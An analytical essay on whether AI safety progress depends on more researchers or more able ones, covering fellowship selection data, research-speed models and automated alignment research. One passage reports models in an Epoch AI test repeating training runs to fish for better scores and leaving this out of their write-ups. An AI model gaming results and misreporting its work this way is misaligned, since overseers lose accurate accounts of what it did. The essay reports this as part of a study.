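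Segerie's experience is a reason to doubt that ability is enough, but it is weak evidence about whether ability helps. He gives no figures, and everyone he invited was very able, which would hide much of any relationship between ability and success. Few of them may have wanted a research career, since even in mathematics only about 22% of Olympiad contestants earned a doctorate. If he had invited 30 people and each had a 5% chance of becoming a successful alignment researcher, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that none of them did.

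It is also unclear what counts as success. Wentworth thinks the field rewards people for working on easy problems, so he would expect those who thrive in it to differ from those who could solve the hard ones. Segerie's observation fits Wentworth's view as well as it fits Segerie's own.

Segerie's other example is Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist who spent time working on safety at OpenAI. Segerie considers him one of the most promising experts to come from another field, but thinks his work at OpenAI didn't really help. In Segerie's view, Aaronson used techniques he already knew from his previous research, which is what Wentworth accuses others of doing. But according to another participant in these debates, Aaronson has said he never really tried to work on the theoretical foundations of alignment. If so, his time at OpenAI doesn't show what would happen if someone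 of his ability tried to work on them.

Segerie acknowledges that this is a single case. It would be weak evidence even if Aaronson had spent years on the central problem and failed, because someone with a 1 in 100 chance of solving it would almost always fail. About 300 people with the same chance would have to try before the probability that all of them failed dropped below 5%.

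## What has been learned from attempts to enlarge the pool of AI safety researchers?

Segerie's symposium was a small test of one way of recruiting, and it produced no figures. Larger training programmes take in hundreds of people a year, and some publish how they choose applicants and what happens to them afterwards.

### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2025 were 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The technical field therefore doubled in three years, an average growth of 26% a year.

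McAleese searched for safety organisations, looked at their staff pages and published work, and guessed how many people at each one worked on safety. The 2025 list had about 70 technical organisations. It leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere, such as academics who split their time between safety and ordinary machine learning. Readers pointed out that Chinese institutes were missing, and a researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with ten full-time equivalents put the real number at about 18. One organisation appeared twice, which inflated the total. But McAleese's later figures for past years are consistently higher than the earlier ones, so one reader inferred that the true number in 2025 could be 50 to 100% higher than the estimate.

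A curve fitted to the same data gives growth of only 21% a year. This is probably too low, because it assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what is known about hiring in the field, lists such a count among the things she would most like to see. Conference papers are a partial substitute. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted by three leading AI conferences since 2019. It classified 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety, 744 from 2025, and 999 from the first two conferences of 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a detectable link to a known safety organisation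 or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019.

Most people who now publish on safety may therefore be missing from any count of people at safety organisations. Many of them are presumably machine learning researchers who changed topic without special training. But the classification is broad, and includes much work on making models robust to hostile inputs by researchers who may not be thinking about catastrophic risks.

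### Five offers for every hundred applicants

Newcomers usually enter safety organisations through a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a research project under an experienced researcher. Some first take an introductory course, such as those run by the non-profit BlueDot, or a bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches the necessary machine learning.

MATS, one of the largest fellowships, is also the best documented. In summer 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone come to about $3.2 million. About three quarters of fellows continue for another six to 12 months.

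MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied that summer. A language model screened out about a tenth of them and graded the rest on research, technical and social skills, which left 804. Mentors then gave some of these applicants work tests or interviews and ranked the ones they wanted. In the end, 126 people (5.7% of applicants) got offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list. In summer 2022, the programme had accepted 33% of applicants.

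Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot intended for 10 to 15 people. It now takes several four-month cohorts a year and pays $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, which comes to about $67,000 per fellow. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) explains that applicants need strong Python programming but no doctorate, publications or earlier experience of machine learning. Anthropic evidently believes that able people can learn the rest quickly, but that doesn't mean many people are able enough.

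Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and says many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

### Would the fellows have joined anyway?

Programmes report that most of their graduates stay in the field. According to MATS, 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a safety start-up. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to between 25% and 50% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety. He found them through LinkedIn, where people who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. He also relied on his own judgement to decide which jobs counted as AI safety.

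The 80% figure is very unlikely to hold for every programme. If 80% of the people finishing in 2026 took full-time safety jobs, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, more than the total McAleese counted in 2025. The gain would be somewhat smaller because some people do two fellowships (21.5% of Clay's sample had). Even so, either McAleese's count misses much of the field or a large share of graduates don't get full-time safety jobs.

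None of these figures has a comparison group. A programme that accepts one applicant in 18 chooses people who already have research experience, good references and a strong interest in the subject, and many of them would have found safety jobs without it. If 80% of fellows end up in the field and 75% of equally strong applicants do so without a fellowship, the programme adds one person to the field for every 20 it trains.

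MATS could roughly estimate its effect on whether people later work in safety by following the 63 people on its waiting list. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list later worked in safety, the 20-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error. A 10-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups also differ slightly in ability, because mentors ranked one above the other, so a lottery among people near the cutoff would be a better test.

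Even a fair comparison would show only how much a fellowship helps the person who gets it. MATS (2026) reports a survey that 123 former fellows chose to answer. Asked what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A résumé, connections and a reference can help one person win a job that another would otherwise have got. That may help employers hire better people, but it doesn't enlarge the field. The number of jobs matters as much as the number of people who could do them, as it did with the Soviet mathematicians who moved to America.

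### What employers say they lack

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an early survey by yams, Jones and colleagues, was based on interviews with 31 senior people in the winter and spring of 2024. It distinguished "connectors", who open new research directions, from "iterators", who run experiments within existing ones, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. According to MATS's summary, safety teams at the big AI companies wanted iterators most, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for amplifiers.

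John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 more interviews in late 2025. Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more of the routine experimental work. They most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers struggle to find people who can lead work independently and who care about the risks.

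Other surveys suggest that research isn't always the scarce skill. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), leaders of 38 organisations named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI among the hardest people to hire. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, employers advertising leadership posts mostly asked for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and rarely emphasised research. Zurek adds that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

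Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field also needs more people to start organisations, because new organisations create the jobs and training places that everyone else needs. He reports that applications to mentor at MATS grow by 50% a year, while the number of researchers put to work grows by only 25%. Zurek suspects that more founders would help but could find no solid evidence of a shortage. One critic of Kidd replied that the largest AI companies could absorb plenty of people if growth were all that mattered, and that new organisations are valuable only when their founders understand the problem well.

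Employers ask for experience and independence far more often than for brilliance. This is probably weak evidence that progress depends on numbers, because employers are describing what they need for the plans they already have. A team with an established agenda hires people to pursue it, and is unlikely to advertise for someone who might show that the agenda is mistaken. Employers would probably give much the same answers even if Wentworth were right that most of the field works on the wrong problems.

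### When mentors limit the places

A senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well. Teichman found that organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. This leaves beginners with few places to learn.

Suppose a programme's mentors can take 120 fellows, and it chooses the best 120 of 1,000 applicants. If ability is normally distributed, the weakest fellow is 1.17 standard deviations above the average applicant. If an advertising campaign brings in another 1,000 applicants of the same quality, the weakest fellow is 1.55 standard deviations above the average. The fellows are better, but there are still 120 of them, and the programme has turned away 1,880 people instead of 880.

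The supply of supervision can also change over time. If one in ten fellows eventually becomes a mentor, each cohort of 120 adds 12 people to a pool of about 100 mentors. A programme that selects people for their ability to run experiments may add fewer mentors, even if its fellows do productive research.

Mentors may not be the only limit, though. Kidd says MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. Plenty of people are therefore willing to mentor, and the shortage is either of mentors MATS considers good enough or of money and space for their fellows. A critic who believes MATS now favours easy problems complains that it has dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the hard ones. Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, presumably because they judge the remaining applicants too weak or can't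 tell which of them are strong.

### Choosing people from their applications

MATS has compared its information about applicants with their mentors' later opinions of them. In three cohorts, an applicant who was admitted had a 70% to 78% chance of having scored higher on a standard coding test than one who wasn't. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that among those admitted, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS (2026) therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

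That recommendation may go too far, because the ratings cover only people who were admitted, and selection makes a test look less useful than it is, as it did with the doctoral students' exam scores. Suppose coding and research skill are unrelated and equally important, a programme admits the top 5% of applicants on their sum, and this sum has a correlation of 0.5 with later ratings. If every applicant took part, coding scores would have a correlation of 0.35 with ratings, but among those admitted it would be only 0.07. The actual average across the three cohorts is lower still, at about −0.09, so the test probably is a poor guide, though it could be more useful than a correlation of zero suggests.

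MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) reports that all the application measures together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Part of this is luck, since seven meaningless measures would explain about 11% of the variation even in the largest cohort, which had 67 people. But the cohorts covered a narrow range of people, which hides some of what applications can predict. MATS believes that applications help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

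The mentors' ratings have problems too. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these scores. The average rating has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Kidd had said that mentors' ratings were consistently rising, while his critic said that the typical fellow had become worse and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. The flat average supports neither claim, though mentors may expect more than they used to.

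For summer 2026 MATS also tried to test research taste directly, by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (MATS, 2026) reports that mentors later ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade on this test and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The test predicted the mentors' decisions about as well as the overall application score did, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should improve the prediction. But the mentors were choosing whom to admit, and nobody yet knows how well those people did. Another worry is that 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points on the test, while honest applicants in the top grade averaged 64.4.

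### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

If experienced researchers can't agree on which ideas are good, a programme will struggle to choose people by their ideas. Baig and colleagues measured how much researchers agree while building TASTE. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three research proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, four of them on each question. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

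Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, compared with 50% by chance. If scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between two researchers' scores. With that correlation, the average scores of two separate panels of ten would have a correlation of about 0.5, so even a panel of ten would be only moderately reliable.

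Discussion between pairs of researchers didn't help by itself. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%. It was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence, but that applied to only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement on such judgements was 59% before discussion, and with so few comparisons the rise could be chance.

The human figure of 77% comes from the easier cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The figure is useful for comparing experts with AI systems, but a fellowship has to choose between applicants who look much alike.

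The best model on these pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% at low effort. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of the other models' results from guessing. Some models switched their choice when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, and hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

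In the recorded discussions, about 37% of disagreements came from problems that more care could fix, such as a misread or confusing proposal, ambiguity about the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems will behave, or different views on what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading won't resolve those disagreements, and only the results of the research could show who was right.

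These ratings don't show that good researchers are impossible to recognise. All the proposals came from the same model using the same method, so they probably differed less in quality than proposals from real applicants would. The raters were also fairly junior and sometimes judged topics outside their speciality. They judged single ideas, whereas a supervisor who works with someone for six months sees dozens of decisions and how they turn out. Teichman's interviewees trust this kind of evidence most. They want references from colleagues they know, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and some find even a three-month fellowship too short to show who can work independently.

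A test like TASTE would be a slow and imprecise way to choose fellows. The researchers took about six minutes over each proposal, so an applicant would need about five hours to judge the benchmark's 50 proposals. Even then, an applicant whose true accuracy was 77% could easily score anywhere between 68% and 86%. The study is also a reason to distrust a quick rejection of a research idea, especially when the person rejecting it isn't sure.

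### Applicants, mentors or a search for talent

A programme's best next step depends on how steeply output rises with ability. Suppose that in the earlier example of a programme with 1,000 applicants and 120 places, the programme's judgement of applicants has a correlation of 0.5 with their real ability as researchers, so that applications explain roughly a quarter of the variation. The exponential model then gives the following increases in the total output of its fellows.

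| Change | Output rises 1.55-fold per SD | Output rises tenfold per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many applicants of the same quality | 7% | 40% |
| Better selection (correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.5) | 14% | 36% |
| Twice as many mentors, and so 240 places | 85% | 37% |
| A fifth as many applicants, but averaging one SD higher | 25% | 275% |

If the slope is shallow, the programme should spend its money on mentors, research managers and jobs, and hardly needs to advertise. Bringing more people into the field helps only if they have somewhere to work or can do without supervision, as the machine learning researchers who take up safety on their own presumably can. The 85% gain assumes that the new mentors are as good as the existing ones, which is optimistic for a programme that already rejects most people who offer to mentor.

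If researchers' contributions rise steeply with ability, adding mentors still helps about as much as adding applicants, because selection is so imperfect that the programme turns away some very able people. Attracting a different kind of applicant helps most by far, for example by approaching physicists or mathematicians who have never considered the subject. This remains true if alignment depends on a single insight, as long as each person's chance of finding it is small and rises with ability in the same way, and others can recognise it.

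Such people would also need a programme that suits them. One mentor complained that fellows have to produce something visible within three months to get their next job, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. That mentor has started choosing people who would be happy to spend it that way. A search for rare talent does little harm if it finds no one, but it does more if it fills scarce places with brilliant people who turn out not to want the work.

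## Can AI systems supply the missing numbers or the missing ability?

Training one good human researcher takes decades. An AI company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can support, which adds researchers of the same ability. When it trains a better model, it can replace every copy at once, raising the ability of the whole workforce.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI systems can do all the work of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If a field gets a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, and λ in the idea production function is 0.5, it produces ideas about 32 times as fast. If λ is 0.32, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about AI companies imply, it produces them only about nine times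 as fast.

Improving the model avoids these losses to crowding. If output rises tenfold per SD of ability and λ is 0.5, making every copy one SD more able raises the field's output as much as running a hundred times as many copies. If output rises only 1.55-fold per SD, it is equivalent to running 2.4 times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because an AI system's ability doesn't fit on the human scale. It may be far better than people at algebra and worse at planning a project. A better model may also need more computing power per copy, so a company could run fewer copies.

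### When the remaining work can't go faster

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models what happens when machines do part of a field's research. (He is not the Jones who wrote *Growth and Ideas*.) His version of the idea production function treats research as a large set of tasks:

dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

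Here Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer, and r is the output of each task. As before, ζ is a constant and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and θ, which sets how strong the bottlenecks are.

When θ is −1, the formula takes the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which depends mostly on the smallest outputs. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1. If a machine raises one output to infinity, the harmonic mean rises only to 2, while an ordinary average would rise without limit. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which θ was about −1 in the median field and seemed to be negative in all of them. That work compared teams of people, though,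 so it may not apply to teams of people and machines.

Jones takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who used it to ask how much being smarter helps with a task and what else limits progress. In Jones's model, the phrase means the percentage by which progress speeds up when machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do. For small improvements, this percentage equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. If that share is a third, machines that are 10% better speed up progress by about 3%.

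Improving machines brings diminishing returns. With θ at −1 and a third of spending going to machines, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast even if machines were infinitely productive, as long as people kept all their present tasks. The figure falls to 1.44 if AI can do only half of the machines' work and the rest still requires microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings.

Having AI take over more of the human tasks speeds up research much more than making AI faster at the tasks it already does. If AI instantly does 80 days' worth of the work in a 100-day project and nothing can speed up the rest, the project still takes 20 days, so progress is at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

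Progress can be faster than this in Jones's model because a laboratory can move people and money to the remaining tasks. If five times as many people finish the remaining work in a fifth of the time, it takes four days instead of 20, and progress is 25 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed-up if nothing can hurry the rest | Speed-up if all the freed researchers hurry the rest in proportion |
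|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The middle column fits work such as waiting for cells to grow, which extra staff can't speed up. Most work is probably somewhere in between. If putting five times as many people on the remaining 20% makes it go only 5^0.5, or 2.2, times as fast, the total speed-up is about 11. Jones's limit for 90% automation is 225 rather than 100 because he assumes that the machines researchers already use become infinitely productive too.

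Jones concludes that a large acceleration depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. With his starting values, progress can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of the tasks humans do, however able the AI is. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a more able model may do tasks that no number of copies of a weaker model could. If the last tasks to be automated are those that need rare ability, then ability limits how fast the whole field can progress.

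The model also suggests that AI should help most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, and less in drug development or particle physics. It is less clear how much AI would help in machine learning, where Forethought names two obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power that experiments and training need.

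Nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. One study tried to estimate this from the spending of four AI companies up to 2024. It found that researchers could easily replace computing power when the calculation included all research computing, but hardly at all when it was based on experiments close to the size of the largest models. The data involved a lot of guesswork, so I wouldn't put much weight on either result.

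### 372 results from 4,000 problems

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

Each problem took a single prompt, which suggests that ability mattered, since nobody had to ask hundreds of times and pick the best answer. But a model can try many approaches in response to one prompt, so it may still have made many attempts at each problem.

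The number of problems mattered. A mathematician with the same 9% success rate who spent a month on each problem would need 333 years to attempt 4,000. Cheap computation made that many attempts possible, and they were worth making because the AI was able enough to solve some of the problems.

A weaker model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would have produced about four results from one attempt at each problem. It would have needed about 98 attempts at each problem to match the stronger model, assuming that every problem was equally hard and every attempt independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because a model that fails to find an idea on the first attempt will often fail on the hundredth too. Running an older model 100 times on each of the same problems would show how much extra attempts can make up for lower ability.

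Mathematics suits this approach because checking results takes comparatively little work. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The count of 372 is a poor measure of progress in mathematics, though, because it gives a small step on an obscure problem the same weight as a complete solution to an important one.

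### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from machine learning comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

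The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

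Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding surprised some well-informed people, which makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

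METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with Jones, because bottlenecks that allow progress to double could still prevent a tenfold speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, progress can double once AI does half of the work.

A large increase in code does not mean an equally large increase in research. One reader commenting on an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a company whose staff spend half their time coding. If each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double the company's output of both code and results. If such a company's code output grows eightfold, it must be using more code per result, perhaps by testing many more ideas that turn out not to work.

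Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International described an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

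Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, as they were for chips, AI may have supplied the extra effort DeepMind needed just to keep its progress steady. The two companies may also use AI differently or measure progress differently. METR's estimate is better evidence than either DeepMind statement because outsiders made it with access to internal data, but it covers only one company.

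### Reinventing a method

Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI can invent new methods. Epoch AI tested whether it can by asking two models to develop a training technique that would match a recent human-invented one they had never seen. The human-invented technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computation on specialised AI chips.

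Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

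Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores. In its reasoning, Fable 5 wrote that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. If 20 runs are equally good, the best will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average by chance alone. A person therefore had to check every result, which uses up some of the time automation saves.

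Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still failed to match it. Owen and Bye infer that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The test covers only one invention. They also say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago, so the scores may soon be out of date.

A study by CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, also suggests that agents have trouble with whole research projects. CRUX asks the researchers who originally worked on a question to grade an AI agent's paper about it (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026), and these researchers rejected the agents' papers.

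These failures are compatible with METR's finding. A company can make much faster progress if AI does the coding and tests many variations while people choose the projects and notice spurious results.

### Can AI do alignment research?

Some AI companies hope to solve alignment by having AI systems do most of the research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, criticises an ambitious version of this plan. That version is based on the assumption that alignment research is slow because researchers aren't capable enough, so it will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

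*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* replies that the main obstacles are structural, and that useful automated research depends on building institutions' capacity to do it. Amdahl's law shows why this could matter. Suppose a ten-month project includes four months of waiting for permission to use a model, computing time and other people's reviews. Infinitely able researchers would still need those four months, so the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. But a company that took the danger seriously could presumably shorten such delays, so they may be more a reason to prepare early than to give up on automation.

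The best evidence for automation is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It tested AI agents on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results.

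The best methods reduced all ten problems, and still worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal on each of the seven. At $4 an hour per agent, this cost about $128, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

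The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the best would have scored about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise above the average. The unseen test shows that luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. But a person who could run 150 experiments might also have done much better.

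Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't help either. Research taste may have mattered little here because each experiment took only half an hour, so an agent that began with a bad idea could drop it and try another the same morning. Taste should matter much more to a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only during long tasks and each test takes days.

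The copies also proposed similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. This did little harm here, since the variety of the agents' ideas was unrelated to their success, but it would matter more on a problem where the usual approach fails.

### Ten papers that are all wrong together

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automation could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a far more capable successor.

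Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if a new model is safe as if it is dangerous, and we initially consider safe and dangerous equally likely. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by 3^10, or about 59,000, so the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 59,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as a single result, and that chance is 25%.

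Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions and blind spots because they have the same training. Human researchers share assumptions too, but people who studied different subjects in different places probably share fewer of them. A thousand copies may therefore add less to our confidence in a conclusion than a few independent people would.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes by AI to be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the remaining errors, but a company might release a misaligned superintelligence before anyone found the mistake. Possible remedies are to train AI on similar tasks that people can judge, or to break hard judgements into easier ones, as in debate. Nobody has yet shown that either works for tasks that people struggle to judge.

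This contradicts Chen and colleagues' results less than it seems to. They chose problems that existing tests can measure and say that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The disagreement is about how much of alignment research is measurable. If 80% is measurable and nothing can speed up the rest, automation makes alignment research at most five times as fast. If Wentworth is right that researchers already prefer the easy problems, automation could mostly add more work on those.

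The pace of alignment research also has to be compared with the pace of AI development. METR measured the twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks, which are more typical of making models capable than of showing that they are safe. AI could therefore double the pace of alignment research and still leave it further behind, because capabilities research may speed up more.

### Which people become more valuable

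In Jones's model, people become more valuable at the tasks machines can't do. That should favour those who direct and judge research over those who write code and run experiments. Most of the technical AI safety organisations Teichman interviewed expected much the same.

Directing the work may be easier to automate than it seems. Chen and colleagues' agents did as well without human directions as with them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimates that people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, though the company was describing incremental work between major changes of approach. People who can choose well among expensive experiments, or see that a whole approach is mistaken, should still be valuable.

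The case for people who judge results is stronger. Epoch AI's researchers could not trust the models' own reports, and in the TASTE study even the best model was worse than other researchers at predicting experienced researchers' preferences. AI systems also produce much more work to judge. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, which would take one person about 160 hours to read at six minutes each, the time TASTE's reviewers spent on a proposal.

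People who run experiments remain useful, because someone must still find out why an automated experiment went wrong. Many researchers also learned to judge experiments from running them. If employers stop hiring beginners for this work, ten years later they may have trouble finding people who can judge experiments well.

Whether judging requires many competent people or a few exceptional ones depends on whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of errors, all three will miss only 0.8%, and many competent reviewers would be enough. But if training has left mainly the errors that nearly everyone overlooks, a fourth reviewer will hardly help. The field would then need someone who notices what the others don't, or a method that makes the errors easier to see.
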